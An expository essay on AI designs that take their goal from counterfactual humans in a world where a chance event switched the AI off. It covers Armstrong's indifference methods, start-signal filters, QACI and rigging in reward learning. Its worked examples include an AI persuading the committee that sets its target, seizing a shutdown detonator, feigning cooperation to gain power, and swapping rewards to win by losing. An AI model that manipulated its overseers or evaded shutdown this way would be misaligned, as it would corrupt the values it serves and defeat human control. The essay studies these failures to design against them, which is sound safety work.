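# How an AI can shape counterfactual humans by acting before the chance event that switches it off

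## The design, and the gap left by a shared past

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence (AI) give an AI system the goal that people would have chosen if a chance event had switched the system off. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the basic idea between 2010 and 2015. It addresses the worry that an AI taking its goal from the people around it may do better, by its own measure, if it changes those people first. If the goal comes from people the AI never had a chance to influence, changing the people who actually exist should gain it nothing.

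The *switch-off event* is a chance event that the AI cannot affect and that would switch the AI off or block its output. The *off-branch* is the possible world in which this event occurred. The AI's *target* is the goal that people in the off-branch set for it by what they want or decide. The off-branch and the actual world diverge at the *branch point*, and everything before then is their *shared history*.

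### Why an AI would change the people it learns from

Writing out human values in full is very hard, so many designs have the AI learn its goal from people while it operates. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) describes a conflict in these designs. The AI must act on its current values while it learns the values it will hold later, and its current values can give it a reason to steer that learning.

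*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives a simple example. A robot at the door of a concert venue decides who gets an "18 and over" wristband. It can give a guest a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID. Later that evening, the same robot works at the bar, where it earns a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. It also loses a point whenever it asks for ID, and whenever a human spot check, which happens one time in a hundred, catches it in a mistake. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and two-thirds of all guests can be correctly judged by appearance as over or under 18.

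A robot scored only on its work at the door gives wristbands to the guests who look old enough. If its points at the bar count too, it gives one to everybody, because that earns an average of 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for sorting guests by their looks. The robot has not malfunctioned. Its designers meant the wristbands to determine what it does, but they let it control who gets one.

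An AI can sometimes influence people's opinions in the same way. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes systems that estimate a person's well-being from behaviour, feedback and language, and whose actions also shape what that person later prefers and believes. A system that only maximises its estimate does not account for those effects, including the risk of manipulation.

An AI has an *incentive to influence* people when it gains, by its own measure, from changing whatever determines its target. *Side-effect influence* is change that the AI causes without gaining from it, just as a widely used tool changes people's habits. Armstrong's design addresses the incentive but does not prevent side-effect influence.

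### Armstrong's recipe

Suppose a committee will decide on Friday what an AI should do, and the AI talks to the members from Monday onwards. If the AI's target is whatever the committee decides, it can use every conversation to steer them towards a more rewarding target. The design adds a random device to the power supply that, one week in a hundred, keeps the AI off from Monday morning until the end of the week. The target is then what the committee would decide if the device had kept the AI off. In the other ninety-nine weeks, the AI runs and has to predict what the committee would have decided without it. Nothing it tells the members during the week can alter that decision, because the AI is off throughout the hypothetical week in which they make it.

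The general recipe comes from Armstrong (2015), in *Un-manipulable counterfactuals*, a very short post on the forum LessWrong:

1. Take a random event X that the AI cannot manipulate. Armstrong's candidates are a well-defined chaotic process, a past result that someone has recorded and not yet revealed, or something in the AI's own decisions, calibrated so that the AI cannot get at the information.
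2. Arrange the world so that what matters depends on X. A device might erase an answer before anyone reads it, or the AI's utility function (the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes) might change if X takes one value and some further condition holds.
3. Define the counterfactual by the other outcome of X. If X = 1 brings the change, the counterfactual is simply X = 0. The designers can set the odds so that X = 1 is almost certain while X = 0 remains possible.

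A chance event, X, determines whether an AI that learns its goal from people runs (X = 1) or is switched off (X = 0). "What people would want without the AI" then means "what people want, given X = 0".

That second phrase is an ordinary conditional prediction. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the same structure in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time his system needs human feedback, it flips a coin with perhaps a 0.001% chance of heads and consults a human if it lands heads. Either way, it acts on the feedback it predicts the human would give on heads. If the system cannot foresee the result of the flip, "what would the human have said?" is the same question as "what will the human say, given heads?", which any useful predictor can attempt to answer. The rare real consultations also give the system a concrete experiment to predict.

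Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, at first misread Armstrong's recipe as a way for an agent to work out the consequences of its own possible choices. Armstrong replied that he had in mind an event, possibly a past one, that could have turned out differently.

The idea goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), which starts from a cruder problem in which a guard is ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong's remedy was to make the detonation depend on a random event X, so that the explosives go off only if X comes out 1, as it almost always does, and to adjust the AI's utility function so that it has no preference between the two outcomes.

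He sorted possible worlds into groups with the same history up to X. Each group E contains worlds where X = 1, which he labelled E₁, and worlds where X = 0, labelled E₀. The X = 0 worlds keep their original utility u. A world ω with X = 1 gets a corrected utility:

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two halves of the group, with each world weighted by its probability. The correction makes these averages equal. The AI then plans as if X will be 0 and the explosives will fail, so it has no reason to disarm them.

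Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement for X, for two reasons. The probability of a quantum outcome stays constant, whereas a probability that only measures ignorance can change as the AI learns more. And if the AI worked out in advance that X = 0 could not happen, the correction would require averaging over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. His second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

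### Where the other world begins

A designer could skip the random device and just say "if the AI had been off", but that phrase leaves open when the imagined history departs from the actual one. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with Gretta, who cracks an egg at 8.00, fries it and eats it. To find out what would have happened had she not cracked it, we keep the past as it was until just before 8.00, insert a small "miracle" (a local breach of the laws of nature) that stops her, and let events run on under the usual laws. Keeping the later facts fixed instead would take many miracles, because the shell in the bin, the egg on her fingers and her memory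 of cracking it would each need one. So the counterfactual history normally matches the actual one until shortly before the supposed change. The egg example specifies the time of that change, but "if the AI had been off" could mean off since this morning, off since its launch, or never built, and people would hold different opinions in each case.

Other theories of counterfactuals have the same problem. One uses the chance the outcome had, given the supposition, shortly before it was settled that the supposition was false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what "shortly before" means. Naming the switch-off event fixes the time. Supposing that the event went the other way also requires no miracle, since the laws of nature allowed both results.

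### What the two worlds have in common

The drawback of this precision is that the two outcomes of X share one history up to the branch point. At that point, the people in the off-branch have the same beliefs and loyalties as in the actual world, and the same memories of whatever the AI has told them. If the committee's device is moved from Monday morning to Thursday night, the AI in the off-branch goes silent on Thursday night, and the committee votes on Friday after four days with it. The target still comes from a world in which the AI is off, but the AI has already shaped the people who live there.

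The shared past lasts until the outcome first affects people, which can be long after the random process itself. Armstrong gives the example of a result that has been recorded but not revealed. If a machine tosses the coin in January and a clerk opens the envelope in June, people live through the same spring whichever way the coin lands, and an AI running that spring is running in both worlds.

Armstrong cannot drop the shared history, because indifference depends on it. In the discussion of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a forum post on the 2010 idea, one reader objected with a lottery example. An agent that values its own death as much as survival buys a ticket and arranges for someone to kill it if the ticket loses. It then survives only in worlds where it won, so death seems to be worth a lottery win too, and the plan seems well worth carrying out. The reply was that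 the scheme only equates worlds with the same history up to X. A world where the ticket lost and the explosives went off gets the value of a world where the ticket lost and the explosives failed. The reader accepted this, but requiring the same history also means that both worlds include everything the AI did before X.

A commenter in the same discussion came close to identifying this gap. An AI that disregarded the explosives could still have a strong interest in influencing people. It would avoid alarming the guard, who might have other ways of stopping it, and would appear cooperative until it had manipulated people into giving it enough power to survive any countermeasure.

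### Persuasion before and after the event

In an invented example, people in the off-branch will choose goal A or goal B as the AI's target. The AI expects to score 10 if the target is A, perhaps because A is easier to achieve, and 1 if it is B. Without the AI's influence, people choose A with probability 0.3. The AI can run one persuasion campaign, which lowers its score by 0.5 and raises that probability to 0.9 among the people it reaches.

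| | The AI refrains | The AI persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Event comes before persuasion | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 | 3.7 − 0.5 = 3.2 |
| Event comes after persuasion | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.5 = 8.6 |

When the event comes first, the campaign reaches only people in the actual world, whose choice doesn't count. The AI loses 0.5 and gains nothing, so it does better to refrain. When the event comes after the campaign, the people in the off-branch have also heard the campaign, and persuading more than doubles the AI's score. The payoffs, the people and the definition of the target are the same in both rows.

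Even a modest campaign can benefit the AI. Each extra percentage point of support for A adds 0.09 to the AI's payoff, so an effort that subtracts 0.5 is worthwhile once it raises support by about six points.

### Why a rarer event gives no more protection

One might expect a very improbable switch-off event to leave the AI with a very weak motive. Why campaign for the sake of a world that will almost certainly never exist? The motive doesn't shrink, because the target depends on what people choose *on condition that* the event occurred. Write ε for the probability of the event. If the campaign comes first, the probability that people choose A, given the event, is

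P(A and event) / P(event) = 0.9ε / ε = 0.9

and ε drops out. With a one-in-ten event the sum is 0.09 divided by 0.1. With a one-in-a-million event both numbers are far smaller and the ratio is the same. The AI collects its score in the actual world, where it pursues the target, so the value of a better target reaches it nearly every time.

Early persuasion is slightly more attractive when the switch-off event is rare. Suppose the AI can score only if it stays on, but the campaign subtracts 0.5 from its score either way. If ε is the probability of being switched off, the net gain from persuading is 5.4 × (1 − ε) − 0.5, which grows as ε approaches zero. The gain is negative only if the AI is switched off more than nine times in ten.

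The theory behind the design predicts this cancellation. In 2010 Armstrong proved that an AI with the corrected utility makes the same decisions before X whatever the probability of X. This helped with the explosives, because the designers could make detonation nearly certain without changing how the AI behaved beforehand. Armstrong and O'Rourke later also proved that an agent that gets a fixed reward whenever some event Z happens behaves exactly like an agent convinced that Z is impossible. The probability of Z enters the sum only as a constant, so it does not affect which plan is best.

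Their result requires Z to be *unriggable*, meaning that no policy of the agent changes its expected probability. A switch-off event is unriggable by construction. But the target depends on the probability that people choose A given the event, which the AI raises from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second row of the table without affecting the event. The AI can therefore rig the target even though the event is unriggable.

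The wristband robot illustrates a possible remedy. Armstrong and O'Rourke replaced "the guest has a wristband" with "the guest would have a wristband if the robot had always checked ID". Always checking ID is the *default policy*, a fixed behaviour that the designers imagine the robot had followed. They work out whether the guest would have a wristband from the state of the world before the robot's first action, so the answer depends on the guest's age, and the robot goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. Such a signal is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that it depends only on facts outside the AI's control. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method doesn't suit cases where people want to control the agent through their actions in the actual world.

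### What a very rare event costs

Designers still have a reason to prefer rare events, since an AI that is off one week in a million loses almost no work. Christiano, commenting under Armstrong's post, warned against making the event very rare.

His first point was that conditioning on an extremely improbable event can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose the device should give X = 0 once in a billion runs, and the AI assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a saboteur having altered it to give X = 0 half the time. Given X = 0, sabotage is now about 500 times as likely as an unaltered device. The AI would then be predicting what people want in a world where someone sabotaged the device. If the device should instead give X = 0 once in a hundred runs, the sabotage hypothesis hardly matters. So the event can safely be only so rare, and the limit depends on how many odd hypotheses the AI takes seriously.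 Christiano added that ruling out such hypotheses by giving the AI an extremely confident model of the world soon causes other oddities.

An AI that is already running has a related difficulty, because everything it observes is evidence that X came out 1. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, which Armstrong wrote with help from Rebecca Gorman, compares this to a juror's situation. A journalist blurts out that the accused took part in a brawl, and the judge tells the jury to assume that he didn't. A juror who accepts the assumption but still treats everything heard in court as evidence has to explain why the journalist made the remark. A conspiracy to frame the accused would explain it, but would also imply that he is innocent, which the judge didn't mean. An AI that assumed it had been switched off but kept today's observations would need equally strange explanations. It has to predict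 using only the evidence available up to the branch point, before the outcome of X showed.

Christiano's second point was that the AI's behaviour becomes very sensitive to what humans do in extremely improbable cases, where they may act oddly. He expected that if a button that works 99.999999% of the time failed, people would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway. A target based on what they did then would reflect their panic as much as their settled wishes. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong similarly feared that if the AI failed to start, people might just turn it on again.

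There are also practical limits on how rare the chance event can be. In Arbital's account of the human in the counterfactual loop, an overseer consulted once a century may have forgotten the job, and a weak predictor needs regular real consultations to learn from. Christiano thought it natural to condition on reasonably likely events instead. For a switch-off event, that means accepting that the AI will actually stay off fairly often.

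## An event that stops the AI from ever starting

The earliest possible switch-off event is one that blocks the AI's start signal. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes one way to build this. The signal travels down a wire, part of which runs through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. If it does, the AI stays off, and that world is the off-branch. The two worlds diverge before the AI has done anything, so none of its acts are in their shared history. In the persuasion example, this is the row where a campaign costs 0.5 and earns nothing.

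Armstrong and Levinstein use the off-branch to measure the AI's impact rather than to define its goal. Their AI has an ordinary goal u and a penalty R for changing the world, and it maximises U = u − μR, where μ sets the weight of the penalty. R grows with the difference between the world where the AI started and the world where it didn't. Both uses of the off-branch need a believable account of what people do when an AI they have built fails to start.

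### How people react to a failed start

If people just turn the AI on again, as Armstrong feared, the second attempt almost certainly works. The off-branch then contains a running AI that talks to the people who should be deciding without it. *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes a second risk. Let ε be the probability that an event X blocks the signal, say one in a million. People who see such an unlikely failure may decide that all their models of the world are wrong and behave erratically.

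Armstrong's remedy hides the rare failure behind a common one. The signal first has to pass a filter Y, which lets it through 99% of the time, and then X, which lets it through with probability 1 − ε. People cannot tell which of the two stopped the signal. The AI may know the difference, and it still defines the off-branch by X. When the AI fails to start, people should reason as follows:

P(Y blocked it, given no start) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) ≈ 1 − 99ε

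Armstrong rounds this to 1 − 100ε. With ε at one in a million, people are 99.99% sure that Y was responsible, so they behave as they would after an ordinary Y failure. A one-in-a-hundred event wouldn't make anyone rethink physics. Y is also likely enough to plan for, and Armstrong thought people might make commitments or take out insurance beforehand so that they wouldn't just try again. This works only if X is much rarer than Y. If ε were one in a thousand, people would be only 91% sure it was Y, and at one in a hundred they would think X and Y about equally likely.

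The remedy prevents one launch in a hundred. It also requires that, when Y blocks the signal, people leave a finished AI off for as long as the off-branch has to last. If they would turn it on after a month, an AI that predicts people well will predict this, and its off-branch will contain a running AI from the second month on.

Designers who accept that cost could drop X and define the off-branch by Y alone. The AI would then condition on a one-in-a-hundred event, which largely avoids the strange beliefs that Christiano warned about under Armstrong's 2015 recipe. The disguise doesn't help with those beliefs, because it changes what people believe while the AI still conditions on a one-in-a-million event. It may also make people careless, since those who know how the scheme works will be nearly certain after a failed start that the AI's target doesn't depend on their decision. So X seems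 worth keeping only where another part of the design needs a very rare event, as many of Armstrong's ideas at the time did.

With either filter, the off-branch is a world where people built an AI, told everyone about it and then saw it fail to start. That differs from a world where no one built the AI, and the failure may change what people want, for instance by making them trust the developers less. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active. Any visible effect would then come from the AI's decisions and not from its mere existence. This could work for a system that delivers one result at the end of a year, but not for one that answers questions every day, since people would notice within minutes that it wasn't answering.

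### What reaches people before the start

A filter on the start signal excludes only what the AI does after the signal. In the committee example, suppose the developers train the AI on recorded text in March, paid raters score its answers in April, the committee tries it for a week in May, and the developers send the start signal in June. The two worlds don't diverge until June, so any members who came to favour goal A during the trial week still favour it in the off-branch. They also still have whatever expectations the developers and the press have given them.

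How bad this is depends on what the May version was trying to do. If training had only taught it to give answers raters liked, any shift in the committee's views was side-effect influence. But if the May version already pursued the target and could tell a launch would follow, it had an incentive to win the members over while it still shared a history with them. The June filter comes too late to remove that incentive.

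So "start" has to mean the first time any version of the AI can affect the people who will set its target. Training on recorded text doesn't count, because reading a text does nothing to its author. Live rating sessions count if the raters are among the people whose wishes matter, and the committee's trial week clearly counts.

The developers could move the event to before the trial, or even let it cancel the training run in March. The committee in the off-branch would then decide without having seen the system. Unlike blocking a signal, cancelling the training run leaves no finished AI for people to switch on anyway. The developers could also leave the event in June and keep committee members out of the trials. That is easier, but the members may still hear about the AI from raters and developers who have spent months with it.

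In every version, humans can still influence what the counterfactual humans want. A company that prefers goal A can campaign for it all spring, and the campaign happens whether or not the AI starts. Armstrong's design was not meant to prevent this, but it means that "what people would want without the AI" can be what the AI's owner persuaded them to want.

### A target set by people who never met the AI

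Branching early has a drawback that grows with time, because the people in the off-branch have no AI and never learn what it discovers. Suppose that in its second year the AI discovers that a common food additive damages the kidneys. If the target is whatever the off-branch people would decide about food policy that year, the AI has to go on supporting an additive it knows to be harmful. The designers could define the target as what those people would decide if someone told them what the AI knows. But then someone has to choose which facts they hear, and in what order. If the AI chooses, it can steer the imagined people much as it could have steered real ones.

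The two worlds also diverge for reasons unrelated to the AI's discoveries. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that whether the signal passes affects where particles end up, and that these differences compound over time. In their example, the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter before a close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to count this as a high impact, since many small things could have swung the election. Their measures therefore compare what one could predict about the two worlds in advance, when the election is a toss-up in both.

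That answer is less comforting when the off-branch supplies the goal. Suppose Alice's government would choose goal A for the AI and Bob's would choose goal B. The AI can then say only that its target is A or B with even odds. More evidence won't settle which, because nobody will ever observe the off-branch. The AI would have to hedge between the two goals even long after the election.

A low-impact AI is partly protected against drift because the penalty R gives it a reason to keep the actual world close to the off-branch. An AI that only takes its target from the off-branch has no such reason, and the more useful it is, the faster the actual world diverges from the one in which people chose its goal.

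A reader's objection to another safety proposal brings out how odd a long off-branch can become. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, the "principals", to guide, correct and control them. They call the approach CAST. In an earlier series of posts on CAST, Max Harms had tried to write the objective as a formula:

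corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀))

π is the AI's policy and π₀ is the "null policy" of doing nothing. V is the principal's values, and P(V|π) is the probability of each possible set of values if the AI follows π. The function sim measures how alike two such distributions are, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0. The second factor lowers the AI's score if the AI changes what the principal values. This uses the off-branch more loosely than Armstrong does, because the AI has to keep people's values near those in the imagined world but doesn't take its goal from that world's values.

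The reader asked what the null policy would imply about the world and about how the principal's values would then develop. Harms had already noticed part of the problem. People whose AI did nothing would presumably deactivate it and build another that did something. If the replacement changed their values, the real AI would score best by changing them in the same way.

Suppose the principal is equally likely to hold values A or B if the real AI leaves the matter alone, but the replacement would have raised the probability of A to 90%. Harms's example of a similarity function is exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The real AI gets a similarity of about 0.6 if it leaves the principal alone and 1 if it raises the probability of A to 90% itself, so a term meant to discourage manipulation rewards it.

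The reader also noticed that such an AI could not protect its principals from manipulation by others, even if they asked it to, because the imagined world includes that manipulation. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, since the AI couldn't even let the principal keep manipulators out with a general tool it had provided, such as a fortress. In the extreme, it might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated them. Harms has since discarded the formula because of a separate flaw in how it measures power.

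The same objection applies when a random filter blocks the AI's start signal. The filter explains why the AI is off, which "doing nothing" does not, and Armstrong's filter Y gives people a reason to plan for it. But they still have years to build a replacement, and the target then comes from people whom the replacement has influenced. Harms's preferred fix was to imagine the AI inactive for only a moment at a time, which gives up the early branch point.

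### Why an early event may be worth its price

There is a good case for stopping the AI from ever starting, despite the drawbacks. If the AI really had no contact with people before the event, and it stays off afterwards, the target is safe from every kind of influence by the running AI, including kinds that nobody has thought of, however capable the AI would have been. The designers don't have to define manipulation or distinguish it from honest advice, and Harms's difficulties suggest how hard that would be. They also don't have to rely on human reviewers to spot persuasion, which reviewers become less likely to do as AI systems get better at it.

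The early event also keeps the AI's unintended influence out of the target. The AI's actual daily users may still pick up its habits of thought, but the people in the off-branch never used it. A later event would let some of those habits into the target, even if the AI gained nothing by spreading them.

The losses also seem easier to manage. People can foresee that a target will go out of date and allow for it by choosing broad principles over verdicts on particular questions. They can also set an early date for the decision, before the worlds have diverged much. By contrast, when an AI has already changed people's minds before the branch point, there may be no way to recover what they would otherwise have thought, or even to notice the loss.

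How persuasive this argument is depends mostly on what one expects of the AI. Relying on outdated information seems a minor drawback if the AI could talk a committee into almost anything, but a major one if it is only modestly persuasive and its discoveries are exactly what people need to choose well. People who want to correct the AI as they go have a further reason to object, because the target comes from the branch where the AI never starts, and actual people have no say over it.

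### QACI: an exchange completed before launch

It is possible to branch early without imagining years of history. Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposed a scheme in which the counterfactual lasts only about a week and ends before anyone launches the AI. The name is QACI, after the "question-answer counterfactual interval" at its centre. It works roughly like this:

1. The user's computer generates a very large random file, the "question", and the user reads it straight away.
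2. If the file contained a readable message instead of noise, the user would spend up to a week on it and store a reply in a second file, the "answer".
3. Later, the user launches an AI whose goal depends on the answer that the user would have stored if the question had been a particular message, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.

The reply is a piece of mathematics that assigns a score to each action the AI could take. The AI outputs the action it expects to score best and then halts. A week is a short time to work out what an AI should do, so the user can reply by requesting another interval, with notes from the first week as its question. The user can build long chains of intervals this way, and can run many in parallel in case the user has an accident in one of them.

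QACI has no switch-off event in the strict sense. A random file could spell out the message by luck, but for a one-gigabyte file the probability is one in 2 to the power of eight billion. An AI that conditioned on that would conclude that somebody had tampered with the computer. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* instead defines a mathematical operation that separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, then combines everything else with a different file. It gives more weight to versions of this operation whose altered worlds share more of their past with the actual world, so the shared history runs up to about when the user opens the file.

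An earlier text, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warns that the mathematics might pick out question-answering processes anywhere in the world, including in the future, so a hostile AI could produce its own answers and take over the goal. The sketch therefore favours exchanges that are causally upstream of the AI, meaning that they contribute to its existence rather than result from it. In the formal version, the AI receives two large bodies of data that help it locate itself in the world. The developers create the second between the question and the launch, and the mathematics requires it to come after the question. Leake and Persson also tag genuine answers with a cryptographic signature and prefer matching files that are closest in time, so that a forger would have to act almost at once.

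In proposing his filters, Armstrong wanted people not to know that the rare event had happened, whereas the QACI user knows the scheme and can tell at once from a readable message in the file that this is the counterfactual week. A character in Leake's post, which is written as a dialogue, worries that the user might go mad on realising that they exist only inside an AI's hypothesis. The reply is that some people understand the situation well enough to do the right thing regardless. That is a lot to expect of a user, but a project can choose its user carefully, which it can't do with a whole society.

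Leake accepts that the AI will follow a static user from its own past. The dialogue includes the objection that people's values change and that nobody should freeze them. Leake answers that a reasonable user would lock in only a world where people can reflect, revise their values and settle their conflicts, rather than the user's present tastes. This depends heavily on one person's foresight, but it partly addresses the problem of the food additive, because a user who will never see the AI's findings can still write a rule for how people should take such findings into account.

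A team could go further and complete the exchange before training begins. The shared history would then also exclude rating sessions and trial weeks, and the imagined world would still have to last only a week at a time. Any effects of earlier AI systems on the user's opinions would remain.

Leake lists protecting the interval from a dangerous AI launched during it as an unsolved problem. Such a launch is unlikely in any single week, but a long chain of replies reruns the same week many times, and small differences can make each run unfold differently. If the chance were one in a million per run, and the runs were independent, a million runs would give about a 63% chance of at least one such launch. Running intervals side by side helps when one user has an accident, because other users can ignore a missing or garbled reply. It may not help against an AI that seizes control of one interval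 and writes a reply that later users find convincing.

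## Changing what a coin will mean before it is tossed

If the chance event blocks the start signal, the AI has no time to act first. If the event comes later, the AI can change people's minds beforehand, as in the persuasion example. A rule that kept the odds of each goal fixed would make doing so pointless, but fixed odds aren't enough. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess player that doesn't change the odds or touch the coin that sets its goal, yet still ends up with the opposite of the goal its designers intended.

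Their paper is about agents that learn what to pursue while already acting. An AI that runs before its branch point is such an agent, so their definitions apply to it directly.

### A child who asks one parent

The paper's running example is a child who is choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks one parent, the mother or the father, and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the reward function for banking, R_B, pays 10, and the one for medicine, R_D, pays 1. (A reward function is a rule that scores a whole course of events.)

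In general, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this n times. The full record is called a complete history, hₙ. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to each candidate environment. The child has four candidates, one for each combination of answers the parents might give.

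A *reward-learning process*, ρ, assigns a probability to each reward function R once the history is complete:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

For the child, ρ gives probability 1 to banking whenever the parent it asked said "banker". The definition is deliberately loose, so an agent that writes a goal on a piece of paper and then adopts whatever goal is written there also has a reward-learning process, though not a good one.

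### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

To test for rigging, take the average of the reward functions that a history might lead to, each weighted by its probability:

e(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) R

The process is *unriggable* if, from any partial history hₘ onwards, the expected value of this average is the same for every policy π:

Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) e(hₙ) does not depend on π

The agent may find out its goal sooner or later, or never, but nothing it does changes the goal it should expect on average.

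An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. There has to be a fixed rule η that assigns goals to environments, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The history appears only in the last factor, as evidence about which environment the agent is in, so learning the goal is the same as learning a fact about the world. Every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable, because no one can plan to shift their own beliefs in a chosen direction by gathering genuine evidence.

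Whether the child's process passes depends on what the child believes beforehand:

- If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.
- If all four combinations are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since each career has even odds whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it.

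To prove that last claim, suppose a rule η existed, and consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so η must assign banking to it. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" forces η to assign medicine to the same world. η can't assign both, so no such rule exists.

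Rigging can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother loses one point under either career. Asking her brings 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father brings 1, so the child asks her, although a future banker and a future doctor would both be better off without losing the point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that any riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

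### The chess player

A fair coin decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess and which reward function it gets. On heads, it plays white and gets R_W, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and gets R_B = 1 − R_W, which is 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can either do nothing or swap the two reward functions. The swap doesn't change which side it plays.

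| Coin | Side the agent plays | Reward without the swap | Reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | 1 if white wins | 1 unless white wins |
| Tails | Black | 1 unless white wins | 1 if white wins |

If the agent does nothing, it gets R_W on heads. If it swaps, it gets R_W on tails. Both have probability ½, so the expected goal is the same and the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Against an equal opponent, and ignoring draws, an agent scores 0.5 on average if it tries to win and close to 1 if it tries to lose. So the agent swaps. The coin is still fair and the agent still can't control it, but each result now gives the agent the opposite goal from the one the designers intended.

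The swap works only before the toss, when its effects on the heads and tails outcomes cancel out and leave the expected goal unchanged. Once the coin has landed heads, swapping would change the expected goal from R_W to R_B with certainty, and a process that allowed this would be riggable.

An AI could do the same to a committee. Suppose the members will choose flood defences as the AI's target in a wet year and irrigation in a dry year, and that the two kinds of year are equally likely. Before anyone knows the weather, the AI persuades them that the opposite policy is wiser, perhaps by arguing that they should build ahead of need. The AI now has to build flood defences in dry years, when no flood will test them, and irrigation in wet years, when the crops would have grown anyway. Each target is still equally likely, so an auditor who checked only how often the committee chose each one would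 find nothing wrong. If the off-branch begins after this conversation, the members will hold the reversed policy there too.

Ryan Carey, commenting under Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested a comparison with treatment effects in statistics. Being unriggable seems to correspond to a treatment having no effect on average, and being uninfluenceable to it having no effect on any individual. The swap changes the goal in every game, but its average effect is zero.

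*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses "uninfluenceable" in a less strict sense. It defines a reward as uninfluenceable if every policy gives the same probabilities for how the reward develops as doing nothing would. The chess player's reward seems to meet this definition, because the odds stay even.

### What Theorem 4 leaves open

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (Theorem 4), though it does not close the loophole. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, with its own set of environments and prior, that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same average reward function after every complete history. In this sense, the two properties are nearly equivalent.

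For the chess player, such a construction might begin with a hidden fact that settles from the start whether white or black ought to win. If the agent does nothing, the coin assigns it the side that ought to win. If it takes the "swap" action, the coin is turned over and the agent has to play the other side. Every sequence of actions and observations has the same probability and leads to the same reward function as in the real game, and the agent has no influence over its goal.

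The story is false, since the swap doesn't affect the coin. The theorem allows for this by letting the new set include environments the designers know are impossible. In one of the paper's examples, the parents have already written down their answers, and the construction needs worlds in which the child's choice of parent changes those answers. The new goals can also be odd. One version for the child uses 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D (B again stands for banker), which no parent recommended.

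Theorem 4 therefore doesn't make anyone safer. The two processes have the same average reward function after every history, so the same policy is optimal for both, and the chess player still swaps and loses.

An unriggable process may also stop being unriggable. A later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, returns to the child, now a robot, and supposes that it finds a parent's diary. Its process was unriggable only because "mother says banker, father says doctor" was exactly as likely as the reverse. The diary will probably make one more likely than the other, and the robot can then push its goal one way by choosing which parent to ask. Likewise, if the chess player learned that its coin lands heads 60% of the time, swapping would lower the probability of R_W from 0.6 to 0.4. When both answers have a single cause, such as an agreement between the parents, new evidence changes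 the robot's expectations for both equally. An AI that keeps learning about the people around it will find a lot of evidence like the diary, so an unriggable process that isn't also uninfluenceable offers little lasting protection.

### Letting a default policy set the goal

Armstrong and colleagues introduce their repair with an example about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable goal, as long as it really follows the instruction. If the instruction refers to what *will* be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. The third version refers to what *would have been* in the envelope then if the designers had not turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

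To turn this into a general method, the designers pick a default policy π₀ and ask, for each environment, what the original process would have learned if π₀ had chosen every action from the first step:

P(R | η₀, μ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | π₀, μ) P(R | hₙ, ρ)

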